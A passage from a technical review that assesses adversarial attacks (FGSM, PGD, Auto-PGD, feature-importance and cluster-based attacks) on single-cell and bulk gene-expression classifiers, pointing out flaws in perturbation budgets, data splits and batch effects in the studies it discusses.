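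FGSM with ε = 1 lowers every term for an A cell by 1, so u falls from 0.1 to −0.9. For a B cell, u rises to 0.9. The network misclassifies both. Retraining then uses the original and altered cells together. One rule that fits all of them classifies a cell as A if u is between 0 and 0.5 or below −0.5, and as B otherwise.

| Cell | u | Original network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, unaltered | 0.1 | A | A |
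| B, unaltered | −0.1 | B | B |
| A, old attack, ε = 1 | −0.9 | B (wrong) | A |
| B, old attack, ε = 1 | 0.9 | A (wrong) | B |
| A, fresh attack, ε = 0.2 | −0.1 | B (wrong) | B (wrong) |

The retrained network correctly classifies 100% of the examples from the old attack, but a new attack with a budget just above 0.1 still makes it misclassify cells, as one did before retraining. The network has learned to recognise the pattern the old attack leaves in the data and reverse its effect.

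The fingerprint is easy to detect. If the genes vary independently, u has a standard deviation of about 0.03 among cells of one type, so the attack shifts it by about 35 standard deviations, far outside the range of unaltered cells. A real network has nine classes and gradients that vary between cells, so its fingerprints would be less uniform, and training might well find a better rule than this one. But this case shows that accuracy on old examples can recover to almost 100% without any gain in robustness.

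The way the researchers divided the data could also have affected the results. They made an altered copy of each of the 2,700 cells. If they merged the copies with the originals before splitting the data 80/20 at random, about four in five altered test cells would have had their originals in the training set. Splitting the cells first, and keeping each altered copy on the same side as its original, avoids this.

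### Could a robust network do so well?

A score of almost 100% against a fresh attack at ε = 1.2 would be remarkable. Mądry and colleagues trained a classifier on fresh attacks, but it reached only 45.8% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 photographs. Simulated cells may be easier to classify under attack, and a rough calculation shows how much easier they would have to be.

An attack that moves every gene by up to ε can bring an A cell and a B cell closer together by 2ε in each gene. A gene can therefore tell the types apart reliably only if they differ in it by more than 2ε, which at ε = 1.2 is 2.4 standard deviations. Suppose a gene is fully on in some types and off in the rest, with no noise, and that the nine types are equally common. If it is on in a share p of the cells, the gap between on and off is

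1 / √(p(1 − p))

standard deviations. For a gene that is on in one type out of nine, the gap is 3.2, and the attack leaves 0.8 of it. For a gene that is on in three types, the gap is 2.1, and nothing is left. At this budget, then, only genes that are almost exclusive to one or two types remain useful, and noise narrows their gaps further.

A network could be truly robust on the simulated data if nearly every cell type had its own strong, clean marker gene. That is possible in a simulation but much less likely in the hippocampus data, which include neighbouring stages of the same cell lineage that the network confused even before the attack.

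### Key genes in the simulated data

The finding that gave the paper its title concerns interpretability. SERGIO's data contained 65 key genes that the researchers had defined in advance. They applied six standard methods for ranking genes by importance to the networks before and after retraining, and counted how many key genes each method found for each cell type:

- Saliency maps use the gradient of the network's output with respect to each gene.
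- Activation maximisation builds an artificial profile that excites a chosen unit as strongly as possible.
- LIME makes many small changes to a profile and fits a simple model to the network's responses.
- Three versions of SHAP divide a prediction among the genes by comparing the profile with a baseline.

For most cell types, the methods found more key genes in the retrained network. Results varied a lot between methods, so the researchers combined them in a "consensus importance score", the number of methods that rank a gene among the top N for a cell type. With N = 20, the combined list improved for almost all cell types.

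A random list of 20 genes would contain about 1.1 key genes on average, since 65 of the 1,200 genes are key, and this is the baseline for judging the counts. The votes of the six methods are also not fully independent. Three of the methods belong to the SHAP family, and the researchers point out that all six approximate the network by a linear model near some point. If retraining makes the network smoother, all six can improve for that reason.

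This is the study's strongest evidence on interpretability, because the right answers were fixed before anyone trained a network. It also does not depend on the recovery figures, since retraining can improve the gene rankings even if the new network remains vulnerable to attack.

### Known genes in real tissue

For the hippocampus, the researchers listed the five highest-scoring genes for each of the 14 cell types. They report that 50 of 59 genes have known key roles in the relevant cell type or in the development of neurons generally. The total of 59 doesn't match the table, whose 70 entries name 57 different genes. Later, the paper uses "50 of 59" for the genes that the consensus score found but a standard comparison of expression between cell types missed. The table marks only 18 genes as missed by that comparison.

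Even if 50 of 59 is right, it should be compared with the result for genes picked at random from those that vary strongly in brain tissue. Such genes are often involved in brain development, so a random list might also do well. The analysis of the 15 top genes per type, which found pathways for nervous-system development over-represented, needs the same comparison.

The paper compares the retrained network's consensus gene lists with lists from standard differential expression, not with lists from the network before retraining. About half of the top 100 genes for astrocytes, and a third for endothelial cells, appeared on both the consensus and the differential-expression lists. Two random lists of 100 from 3,001 genes would share about three, so the network's rankings reflect real biology, but they might have done so without adversarial training. The evidence that retraining improved the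 rankings comes from the simulation.

The microglia list contains P2ry12 and Hexb, two well-known microglia markers, alongside Nrgn and Cplx2, which are typical of neurons. In the pancreas, the list for insulin-producing beta cells includes an insulin gene, Ins2, but also Gcg, the gene for glucagon, which alpha cells make. Genes typical of other cell types can still be useful to a classifier, since a cell full of glucagon transcripts, for example, is probably not a beta cell. But a biologist who read the beta-cell list as a set of markers would be misled.

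Sadria and colleagues themselves warn of false markers and of important genes that go undetected, and recommend simulated data as a check.

### Why retraining might improve the gene rankings

The researchers suggest that adversarial training keeps the network's gradients closer to the data manifold, the set of profiles that real cells can have. An ordinary network is trained only on profiles in that set, so its training doesn't control how it responds to others. Its gradient can point in directions in which no cell varies, and these directions may cause a gene to rank highly. Training on altered profiles penalises sensitivity to such directions. The researchers call this explanation speculation and base it on work in other domains.

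A simpler explanation is that adversarial training makes the network rely on fewer genes. For logistic regression with two classes, the worst perturbation lowers the margin m by exactly ε‖w‖₁, so adversarial training minimises

ln(1 + exp(−m + ε‖w‖₁))

Retraining against the attack works much like an ℓ1 penalty, a standard technique that sets many weights to zero. A gene keeps a large weight only if it contributes more to the margin than the attack can remove by changing that gene's expression. The genes that keep large weights are those whose expression differs greatly between cell types, as one would expect of the key genes in a simulation.

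The training method that takes less compute would have some of the same effect. Suppose a gene differs by 3.2 standard deviations between two types, so that A cells are 1.6 above the midpoint. An attack with ε = 1.2 leaves them 0.4 above it, so the gene indicates the same type in altered and unaltered cells. If the difference is only 1, A cells start 0.5 above the midpoint and end 0.7 below it. The gene then gives contradictory evidence, and retraining would tend to make the network use it less. This could explain how rankings improve even if robustness does not.

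A network's confidence could also affect gene rankings based on its gradients. When the network is so confident that its gradients almost vanish, the rankings depend on tiny differences. Retraining usually makes a network less confident, so the rankings might get cleaner even if the network uses much the same genes as before.

Work in neighbouring fields suggests that the effect is not specific to attacks. *Interpretable Deep Learning for Regulatory Genomics*, a research summary from the Koo Lab, which studies DNA-sequence models, classes adversarial training, Gaussian smoothing and regularisation together as "robust training" and reports that models which learn robust features are generally easier to interpret. Conversely, Noack, Dou and Li (2019) trained image networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 to have interpretable gradients, and the networks became more resistant to ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. A common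 cause, such as a smoother network, would explain both results at least as well as an effect specific to adversarial examples.

Comparing four networks trained on the same simulated data could separate these explanations. One would be trained normally, one with an ℓ1 penalty, one on profiles with random changes of ±ε, and one with fresh PGD attacks. The measure would be the number of key genes that each network ranks in its top 20. If the ℓ1 network did as well as the PGD network, sparsity would be the likely cause, and laboratories that only want better gene lists could skip the attacks. Repeating the training with ten random seeds would show whether the differences between methods exceed the variation between seeds.

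Retraining does not ensure that a network uses the right genes. In *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) note that adversarial training can greatly improve robustness without guaranteeing that decisions rest on meaningful features, and they propose also guiding the network's explanations during training. In expression data, a batch effect could cause this problem. If one laboratory supplied all the T cells, and its equipment shifted the measured expression of some genes by more than 2ε, nothing in adversarial training would discourage the network from using those genes.

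Perturbations can also help find marker genes more directly, without retraining a classifier. *ACE*, by Lu, Yu and colleagues, presents a single deep-learning framework that compresses single-cell profiles, clusters them, and uses small adversarial changes to identify the genes that distinguish one cluster from another. The usual workflow does these steps separately, so it picks markers without accounting for the nonlinear compression or for dependence between genes.

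### Work since 2023

Later research on attacks against single-cell models has mostly not focused on PGD. *RobustCell* (August 2026) proposes a combined framework for attacking and defending methods that analyse transcriptomic data. It defines an attack as any perturbation of benign data that can significantly reduce a method's performance, which includes technical disturbances as well as gradient-based perturbations. In 2025, Fievet and colleagues had already used attacks that work differently from PGD to find weaknesses in several popular cell-type classifiers.

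Researchers have also turned from small MLPs to foundation models, large networks pre-trained on millions of cells and then adapted to tasks such as cell-type classification. *Fundamental Limitations of Foundation Models in Single-Cell Transcriptomics* compares three of them, scGPT, SCMAMBA-2 and Geneformer, with the statistical program Seurat on cell-type classification under Gaussian noise. This test is relevant to measurement error but only weakly indicates how well the models would withstand PGD.

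In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with the training data so that a hidden trigger in a profile later makes the classifier give an answer the attacker chose. Feng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling potential threats*, described the danger for pre-trained single-cell models, whose developers collect data from many sources. *OmicsDefense* proposes a filter that looks for poisoned samples. Across seven foundation models and two datasets, of human pancreas and myeloid cells, the filter cut the success rate of backdoor attacks by 98.7% on average while preserving accuracy on clean data. PGD needs no access to the training data and leaves no poisoned samples in it, so such a filter does not protect against it.

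The most closely related large PGD results are for models that read DNA sequences. DNA is a string of letters with no small steps between them, so gradient attacks often change the embedding, the list of numbers that the model uses to represent each piece of the sequence. *SafeGenes* (2025) applied FGSM with ε = 0.01 to the embeddings of models that predict the effects of genetic variants. A change of 0.01 in an embedding does not correspond to any particular mutation, so this budget is even harder to judge than one measured in standard deviations of gene expression. Attacks on the embeddings of single-cell foundation models would have the same problem.

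*GenoArmory* (2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences for such DNA models, gives a reason to test a retrained network with more than one attack. On a task of predicting a chemical mark on the proteins that package DNA, adversarial training had a defence success rate of 57.4% against PGD. The rate was 33.8% against TextFooler and 0.2% against BertAttack, two attacks that replace pieces of the sequence and were originally developed for language models.

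## Attacks on tumour and infection classifiers

The main study of PGD on disease classifiers is the 2024 paper *FIMBA*, in which Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi attacked networks that detect tumours and others that detect COVID-19. Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, reduced the accuracy of four of the six networks to 0.3% or less. But the perturbation budget was very large, and the diagnosis was closely tied to where each sample came from, so these results are weak evidence of how easily a realistic error would change a diagnosis.

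### Two diagnostic tasks

The tumour task combines bulk profiles from TCGA, TARGET (childhood cancers) and GTEx (healthy tissue). After cleaning, the table had 18,673 samples, 10,506 of them tumours and 8,167 normal. The researchers filtered 60,498 genes down to 2,881. This dataset is bulk, although they describe both of their datasets as single-cell data.

The COVID-19 task used 2,000 genes and 50,000 cells drawn at random from a lung atlas of 116,314 cells. The sample included 34,233 cells from people who had died of COVID-19 and 15,767 from controls. Each cell's label is its donor's diagnosis, so the classifier does not detect whether the cell itself is infected.

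Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi scaled each gene's expression to the range −1 to 1, trained on a random 67% of the profiles and tested on the rest. They used two models built from decision trees, a random forest and XGBoost, and three neural networks: a small convolutional network (CNN), a deeper CNN called ResNet18, and a vision transformer. They ran FGSM and Auto-PGD only on the neural networks, because decision trees have no gradient for these attacks to follow.

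### Profiles as images

Convolutional networks take images as input, so the researchers folded each profile into a rectangle as close to square as possible. For example, 2,000 genes fit into 40 rows of 50. A convolutional filter combines the values in small patches of this rectangle, although gene 1 sits beside gene 2 and above gene 51 only because of the column order in the file.

PGD works on such a network without modification. Folding rearranges the values without changing them, so each entry of the gradient still belongs to one gene and ε keeps its meaning. However, the network depends on the gene order, so shuffling the columns and retraining would produce a different network, perhaps with different weaknesses. Repeating the experiment with a few shuffled orders would show how much the results depend on this arbitrary choice.

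### Accuracy after FGSM and Auto-PGD

Both attacks had a budget of ε = 0.5 and a step-size setting of 0.3. FGSM takes only one step, so it is unclear whether that step was 0.3 or 0.5. The table gives the share of profiles that each network still classified correctly.

| Task | Attack | ResNet | CNN | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour or normal | FGSM | 0.081 | 0.001 | 0.186 |
| Tumour or normal | Auto-PGD | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.121 |
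| COVID-19 or control | FGSM | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| COVID-19 or control | Auto-PGD | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.323 |

The tumour data came from UCSC Xena, whose RNA-sequencing values are already log-transformed, according to its documentation, *Data and datasets*. If a gene's log2 values span 12 units, the attack can shift its expression value by a quarter of that range, or 3 units, which is an eightfold change in expression.

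The budget also looks large in standard deviations. Among 18,673 roughly normal values, the highest and lowest are about eight standard deviations apart, so ε = 0.5, a quarter of the range, is about two standard deviations. By the earlier calculation, a perturbation that moves every gene this far is about 1.4 times as long as the distance between two random samples. If a gene's values are instead spread evenly over its range, ε = 0.5 is 0.87 standard deviations, still above the earlier limit of 0.71.

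It is doubtful that a tumour profile still describes a tumour after a perturbation of this size. The near-zero accuracies show that changes within the box can reverse the networks' predictions, but not that small changes can. Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi report no other budget for these two attacks, so their results don't show at what budget accuracy begins to fall.

### A stronger attack with a weaker result

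On COVID-19 cells, FGSM reduced the transformer's accuracy to 0.1%, while Auto-PGD, normally the stronger attack, reduced it only to 32.3%. Every perturbation available to FGSM within the budget was also available to Auto-PGD, so Auto-PGD missed a successful perturbation for at least 32.2% of the test cells. The transformer's true robust accuracy at this budget is at most 0.1%, but a reader who saw only the Auto-PGD results would wrongly conclude that it resists attack better than the other two networks.

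Step sizes that are too small can cause such a reversal. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, found one in a small MLP that detects malicious network traffic from standardised data. They averaged its accuracy over budgets from 0 to 0.30 and varied the step size of a ten-step PGD attack:

| Attack | Step size α | Total reach (10α) | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | ε | ε | 0.713 |
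| PGD | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.776 |
| PGD | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.761 |
| PGD | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.724 |
| PGD | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.679 |
| PGD | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.674 |

PGD beat FGSM only when its ten steps could cover the largest budget. Ten steps of 0.01 total only 0.10, a third of a budget of 0.30. This explains PGD's failure to beat FGSM more simply than repeated clipping at small budgets, the cause Rajhans and Khawarev give.

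That explanation does not fit the COVID-19 transformer, because two steps of 0.3 are enough to reach a budget of 0.5. Vanishing gradients at the original profile are also an unlikely cause, since FGSM depends on those gradients and succeeded almost every time. The problem is probably how Auto-PGD was run. The paper does not state the loss or the number of iterations and restarts, and the attack's first step of 0.3 was much shorter than the 2ε (here 1.0) that Croce and Hein recommend.

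The surviving 32.3% is also close to the share of control cells in the dataset, 31.5%. Auto-PGD may have flipped nearly all the COVID-19 cells and hardly any controls, much as the attack on the ballot-paper network worked for only one class. The match could be a coincidence, and the paper does not split the Auto-PGD results by class. The transformer's 12.1% on the tumour task may also be too high, because the other two networks fell to 0.2% or less on the same data.

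### The black-box baselines

Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi also ran two attacks that use only a model's outputs. Zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO) estimates the gradient from how the loss changes when inputs are altered slightly. The pixel attack searches for a few inputs that change the prediction when altered. Across five models and two tasks, accuracy under these attacks was above 0.9 in 18 of 20 cases. The two exceptions were the CNN (0.782) and the transformer (0.889) under ZOO on COVID-19 cells.

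The researchers acknowledge that these attacks largely failed. On the tumour task, ResNet was still 99.5% accurate under ZOO but only 0.1% accurate under Auto-PGD. The attacks did not share a budget, so part of the gap may come from how much each was allowed to change a profile. The researchers had also modified some of the attacks to make them faster. The pixel attack is further limited because expression data are highly redundant, so a few altered genes rarely outweigh the rest.

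These weak attacks are the only standard ones used on the two tree models in the comparison, so the models' high scores should not count as evidence of robustness. Rajhans and Khawarev attacked an XGBoost model that detects phishing websites. Its average accuracy was 0.980 under ZOO but 0.362 under Square Attack, a random-search method.

### The feature-importance attack

The study's own attack needs the model's outputs and a labelled dataset, but no gradients. It works in four steps:

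1. Collect profiles that the model misclassifies without any attack.
2. Find the one closest to the profile under attack.
3. Rank the genes by their influence on the model's output, using SHAP. Ten profiles were enough to get a stable ranking.
4. Move the top-ranked genes most or all of the way to their values in the misclassified profile.

The attack aims to make the altered profile resemble one of the model's natural mistakes. If the original and the misclassified profile both come from tumours, the result may well be a plausible tumour profile that the model classifies as normal. A variant instead moves the expression values towards those of a correctly classified profile of the opposite class, and it worked particularly well on XGBoost. Its successes are harder to interpret because the altered profile's new label may be correct, as with the tissue generator TSPG.

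Changing any single gene did little damage. The damage grew steeply once the attack changed more than about 400 genes, which is 14% of the genes in the tumour table and 20% in the COVID-19 table. Beyond that point, the neural networks lost accuracy steadily, while the tree models' accuracy levelled off after 500 to 600 genes on the tumour task and 800 to 1,250 on the COVID-19 task. A cruder attack, which gave randomly chosen genes random values between −1 and 1, also did great damage eventually, including to the tree models.

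This attack limits the number of genes changed but not the size of each change, so a gene's expression value can move anywhere within its range. The attack's results are therefore not comparable with those of Auto-PGD at ε = 0.5.

The researchers also trained a VAE to produce misleading profiles that an attacker could slip into public datasets. It made 1,000 in about 45 seconds. Its mean squared error on the tumour table was 0.205, which is a typical error of 0.45 per gene. That is nearly as large as the Auto-PGD budget, though the researchers call the output a close match to real data.

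### Spectral similarity

To estimate how easily someone could detect an attack, Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi treated the expression values as a signal, like a sound recording. They joined the profiles and used a Fourier transform to measure how much of the signal's variation occurs at each frequency. They then compared the results from before and after the attack using the structural similarity index (SSIM), an image-processing measure that equals 1 for identical images.

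For the three neural networks, the scores were:

| Attack | Tumour task | COVID-19 task |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.85–0.89 | 0.33–0.43 |
| Auto-PGD | 0.96–0.99 | 0.68 |
| Feature importance | 0.89–0.91 | 0.84–0.99 |
| Random genes and values | 0.004–0.005 | 0.01–0.04 |

The feature-importance attack thus looks stealthier than Auto-PGD on COVID-19 cells and less stealthy on tumours. This comparison means little, because frequency has no meaning for a list of genes. Suppose an attack changes four neighbouring genes by +1, −1, +1 and −1. All the power of this change is at the highest frequency. If the file listed the same genes so that the changes read +1, +1, −1, −1, none of the power would be at that frequency, although the biology would be identical. Reordering preserves only the spectrum's total power, which depends just on the Euclidean length of the change.

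Joining the profiles also hides changes to any one of them, since a single falsified patient record would barely alter the spectrum of thousands. The average conceals large differences in the study's results. The feature-importance attack on the random forest scored 0.751 for the COVID-19 data as a whole but 0.095 for the false negatives. ZOO scored 0.998 or more in every case, mainly because it changed so little. The Mahalanobis length of the perturbation would be a better measure, since it does not depend on gene order.

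### Tumours and normal samples from different projects

All the tumours in the first task came from TCGA or TARGET, and most of the normal samples came from GTEx. The original download had 19,131 samples, which matches the 10,535 from TCGA, 734 from TARGET and 7,862 from GTEx reported in *Reclassifying tumour cell cycle activity in terms of its tissue of origin*. The normal TCGA samples listed for the same database in *TRPV4 is a Prognostic Biomarker that Correlates with the Immunosuppressive Microenvironment* total only 710, so about 91% of the 8,167 normal samples must be from GTEx. A classifier using only the source of each sample would be right about 96% of the time if it labelled GTEx samples normal and all others tumours.

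Projects are easy to tell apart because they collect, store and sequence tissue differently. In *Unifying cancer and normal RNA sequencing data from different sources*, Wang, Armenia and colleagues (2018) reprocessed TCGA and GTEx samples of bladder, prostate and thyroid through one pipeline. Tissue was then the strongest pattern in the data, but project was still the second strongest until they applied an explicit statistical correction. The tumour data in *FIMBA* had been processed with Toil, a uniform pipeline that UCSC Xena describes as removing "computational batch effects", but Wang and colleagues point out that Toil leaves the other differences between projects in place.

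These differences affect predictions. *A comparison of RNA-Seq data preprocessing pipelines for transcriptomic predictions* trained tissue classifiers on TCGA and found that batch correction improved their results on GTEx.

The *FIMBA* networks learned more than which project a sample came from. ResNet and the transformer were still 99.5% accurate on the tumour task under the ZOO attack, so both must have classified most of the TCGA normal samples correctly. But a network can still use the project to classify the easy cases and biology to classify the rest.

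If the classifier relies on differences between the TCGA and GTEx projects, PGD can turn "tumour" into "normal" by making a TCGA profile look as if GTEx had processed it. This reliance could raise or lower the measured vulnerability. If the projects differ by slight shifts in thousands of genes, PGD can easily reverse them, which would make the classifier look fragile. A large, clean difference would give the network wide margins and make it look robust. In both cases, the result depends as much on differences between laboratories as on the disease.

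One check is to compare normal samples of the same tissue from the two projects and note which genes are higher in GTEx. If PGD raises those genes and lowers the others when it turns tumours into "normal" samples, it is exploiting the difference between the projects. A cleaner experiment would use only TCGA, which has 1,098 tumours and 113 normal samples for breast tissue alone. *An approach for developing a blood-based screening panel for lung cancer*, which faced the same problem with DNA mutations, used several studies and averaged accuracy across them so that the largest did not dominate.

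### Cells from the same patients

The COVID-19 atlas covers only 26 people (19 patients and seven controls). A random sample of 50,000 cells contains about 1,900 cells per person, and a random split puts about two-thirds of each person's cells in the training set. The networks could therefore have recognised donors instead of disease.

Cang and Sun (2026), in *Cell-level random splits leak group-owned answers in single-cell benchmarks*, measured how much splitting cells at random can inflate a classifier's accuracy. They used brain immune cells from 85 donors, 40 of whom had dementia. Their model classified 73.8 donors correctly on average with cells split at random, but 59.2 when they held out whole donors. They then shuffled the diagnoses among the donors to remove any disease signal. The random split still gave an AUROC of 0.958, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while holding out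 donors gave 0.493.

The gap is not always so large. Chen, Li and Battle (*Evaluation design shapes estimates of cross-donor generalization in single-cell classification of cell-type*, 2026) found that random splits gave consistently higher scores on blood and lung cells, but made little difference where the cell types were very easy to separate. The COVID-19 task is closer to the dementia case because its labels describe donors rather than cells.

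For a network that recognises donors, a successful attack may only have made one person's cell resemble another's. Cells from new patients would probably start closer to the decision boundary, or on the wrong side of it, so robust accuracy at small budgets would be lower than on the random split. At ε = 0.5 this makes little difference because accuracy is already close to zero.

The COVID-19 tissue came from autopsies, while the control tissue came from surgery or biopsies before the pandemic. Even with donors held out, a network could separate the two groups by changes that occur after death, and PGD would then measure how easily those changes can be disguised. There are also only seven controls, so holding out a third of the donors would put only two or three controls in the test set.

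The bulk data have a milder version of the donor problem. Wang and colleagues describe GTEx as more than 9,000 samples from 544 people, so a random split puts different tissues from the same person in both the training and test sets.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent FGSM or PGD results on disease classifiers for bulk RNA-sequencing, microarray or multi-omics data (expression combined with other molecular measurements) are hard to find. In 2025, Fievet and colleagues named FGSM and PGD as the two white-box attacks that researchers had applied to single-cell data, citing work on cell types. *SafeGenes* and *GenoArmory*, from the same year, attacked sequence models rather than expression classifiers.

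## Classifiers that give PGD no usable gradient

Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi could not run Auto-PGD on their random forest or XGBoost model because decision trees have no gradient. Several published cell-type classifiers have the same problem. An analyst can instead test changes one by one, run PGD on a differentiable copy of the classifier, reuse adversarial examples made for another model, or perturb a model's internal representation of the profile. With any of these methods, an altered profile is a successful attack on the original classifier only if that classifier mislabels it.

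### Why the gradient disappears

A decision tree sorts a profile by a series of thresholds, such as whether a gene's standardised value exceeds 0.8. Raising the gene from 0.3 to 0.7 changes nothing, while raising it to 0.9 may send the profile down another branch. The output is therefore flat between sudden jumps. A random forest averages hundreds of trees, which makes the jumps smaller and more frequent, but the slope between them is still zero. PGD moves each gene by α times the sign of its slope, so a zero slope leaves every gene unchanged. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, accordingly mark CAPGD, the constrained version of PGD, as not applicable to random forests and XGBoost.

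Marker-based rules can also give PGD no usable gradient. The program scType scores each cell type using lists of genes that should be present or absent, then gives a whole cluster of cells the most common label, based on a vote count that changes only in jumps.

Some neural networks convert expression values to ranks or bins before the first layer, which leaves PGD no usable gradient with respect to those values. Geneformer, a large model pretrained on single-cell data, takes as input a list of genes sorted by relative expression. If the top two genes have values of 2.0 and 1.5, lowering the first by 0.3 leaves the order unchanged. Other models group expression values into bins. *CellxPert* (2026) uses 50 fixed bins per gene. If those bins covered values from 0 to 10 evenly, each would be 0.2 wide, and a change of 0.05 would usually leave a value in the same bin.

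Replacing a random forest with a differentiable classifier, such as a support vector machine (SVM), makes the attack possible but tests a different classifier.

### Switching genes on and off

The simplest substitute is to change some genes and run the classifier again. Fievet and colleagues built their package *adverSCarial* around this idea and tested five classifiers:

- scType, which uses marker genes.
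- CHETAH, which works through a hierarchy of cell types.
- scAnnotatR, which uses SVMs.
- scRF, a random forest of 500 trees.
- scMLP, the small neural network described in the first section.

The four datasets contained blood cells from a healthy donor, cells from breast-cancer metastases in a lymph node and in a liver, and fetal kidney cells from six donors. Each dataset had between 2,700 and about 10,800 cells.

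A single-gene attack alters one gene in every cell of a cluster and succeeds if the cluster's label changes. It can set the gene to its 1st percentile (off) or 99th percentile (on), shift it up by several deciles, or give it an extreme value more than a hundred times the largest in the dataset. Testing 20,000 genes at ten seconds each would take 55 hours, so the package divides the genes into 100 groups and alters all the genes in a group at once. If the label changes, the package keeps halving the group until it finds a single gene that changes the label.

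The table gives the number of successful single-gene attacks across the nine cell types in the blood data:

| Classifier | Up five deciles | 1st or 99th percentile | Extreme values |
|---|---|---|---|
| scType | 7 | 185 | Over 1,500 |
| CHETAH | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| scAnnotatR | 0 | 6 | 80 |
| scRF | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| scMLP | 0 | None reported | About 200,000 |

The blood data had about 13,700 genes, so with nine cell types and two kinds of extreme value (high and low), about 247,000 attacks on the network were possible. About four in five succeeded. A network multiplies each input by a weight, so a large enough value in almost any gene can outweigh all the others. In a decision tree, by contrast, a value far above a threshold has the same effect as one just above it.

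The 200,000 successes provide little information about the small changes that PGD looks for. They mainly show that the pipeline needs a check for impossible values, which Fievet and colleagues also recommend. The zero successes against the random forest are evidence, but not proof, that no single gene controls its output. The search can miss a gene that would change the label on its own, because it discards the whole group if the other genes in it cancel the effect.

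Some of the successful attacks seem to produce biologically wrong labels. Switching on the gene ICAM1 in naive B cells made scType classify them as endothelial cells, which line blood vessels. Altering one gene should not normally be enough to turn a B cell into an endothelial cell.

By contrast, the package's max-change attack searches for the largest set of genes it can alter *without* changing the label. It splits the genes into smaller and smaller sets and combines those that make no difference. The remaining genes form the cluster's "signature". For scType and B cells, the signature had 27 genes, so the attack could switch on all the others without affecting the label. In examples from the lymph-node data, the signature had 793 genes for CHETAH and 4,506 for the random forest.

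Every classifier had at least one combination of cell type and alteration with an empty signature, meaning that changing all the genes did not change the label. PGD cannot reveal this insensitivity because it searches only for small changes that alter a label. A classifier could have perfect robust accuracy and still label a profile "B cell" when it no longer resembles any cell.

### Cluster-based gradient descent

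Fievet and colleagues also devised cluster-based gradient descent (CGD), which combines changes to many genes. It replaces the gradient with finite differences, meaning that it changes a gene and measures how the classifier's scores respond:

1. Run the classifier on a cluster and note its most likely cell type, A, and the second most likely, B.
2. Rank the genes by how strongly their expression differs between clusters.
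3. Raise the first gene in every cell and record how each cell's scores for A and B change.
4. Compute a slope for each cell, which is the change in B's score minus the change in A's.
5. Starting from the original values, raise the gene in cells with a positive slope and lower it in cells with a negative slope. Skip cells with zero slope and cells already labelled B.
6. Classify the cluster again. Stop if its label is B, and otherwise repeat from step 3 with the next gene.

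Each change follows the formula

new value = x + sign(slope) · (α|x| + ε)

where x is the gene's current value in that cell. With α = ε = 0.5, a value of 2 moves by 1.5 and a value of 0 moves by 0.5. With α = ε = 10, the same values move by 30 and 10. CGD uses the same distance to test a gene and to move it. A fairly large distance is helpful against a random forest, because a tiny test change would cross no thresholds and give a slope of zero.

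CGD and PGD use the same two Greek letters for different settings:

| | PGD | CGD |
|---|---|---|
| Information needed | Gradient | Output scores |
| Changed in one step | All genes in one profile | One gene in a whole cluster |
| α | Step size | Part of the step proportional to the gene's value |
| ε | Largest total change | Fixed part of the step |
| Limit on the total change | ε, in a chosen norm | None |
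| Returns to the same gene | At every iteration | Never |

CGD and PGD results at ε = 0.5 are therefore not comparable. CGD also must run the classifier at least once per gene, while PGD gets the slopes for all genes from one backward pass.

The next table shows how many genes CGD altered before scMLP changed a cluster's label:

| Original label | New label | Genes, α = ε = 0.5 | Genes, α = ε = 10 |
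|---|---|---|---|
| CD8 T cell | Natural killer cell | 151 | 3 |
| Blood-vessel smooth muscle cell | Fibroblast | 2,121 | 43 |
| Mesenchymal cell | Kidney epithelial cell | 1,109 | 55 |
| Macrophage | Monocyte | 1,806 | 65 |

An attack that changes fewer genes can still move a cell further. If the inputs are standardised, a cell that receives all 2,121 changes at the low setting moves a Euclidean distance of at least 0.5 × √2,121 ≈ 23, while one that receives 43 changes at the high setting moves at least 10 × √43 ≈ 66. Every altered gene at the high setting moves by at least ten standard deviations, so these attacks resemble the ones with extreme values, and the low setting is more informative about technical error.

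On one cluster of blood monocytes, with α = ε = 1, CGD had to alter 4 genes to change scType's prediction, 9 for scAnnotatR, 290 for the random forest and 296 for the neural network. The random forest had withstood every single-gene attack, but at this setting it failed after about as many gene changes as the neural network.

These successes all change the original classifier's output, but they are limited evidence of its vulnerability. CGD works through its list without undoing unnecessary changes, so the number of altered genes is only an upper bound on the number required. The more serious problem is that CGD starts with the genes that best distinguish the cell types and pushes them towards B, so after hundreds of changes B may be a reasonable label. Fievet and colleagues acknowledge that less conspicuous genes might be better targets for an attack.

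They did not run PGD on scMLP, although the network has gradients. They list PGD as a possible addition to the package. Running both attacks on that network, with the same limit on the total change, would show how many errors PGD finds that CGD misses.

### A differentiable stand-in

PGD can also attack a copy. The analyst trains a neural network to imitate the original classifier, runs PGD on the imitation, and then gives the altered profiles to the original. Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, did this with XGBoost and two other models that detect malicious network traffic:

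1. They ran the original model on ordinary records and stored its class probabilities.
2. They trained an MLP with two hidden layers of 128 units to reproduce those probabilities.
3. They ran 50 steps of PGD with momentum on the MLP, starting with α = ε/4 and halving it every ten steps.
4. They gave the altered records to the original model and counted the predictions that changed.

The stand-in MLP agreed with the original model on about 98 to 99% of unaltered records. On one dataset, with ε = 0.5 on standardised features, the attack changed 64.7% of XGBoost's correct predictions, while random noise changed 26.1%. The noise was drawn uniformly between −ε and ε, so it was smaller than a full PGD perturbation, which may explain part of the gap. The direction computed on the MLP probably still helped a good deal.

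The noise control mattered more for another model, TabICL. On the second dataset, PGD's success rate exceeded that of noise by 35.1 percentage points at ε = 0.05 but by only 0.6 points at ε = 0.5. At the larger budget, TabICL failed under almost any disturbance, so the high success rate was not evidence that PGD had found a particular weakness.

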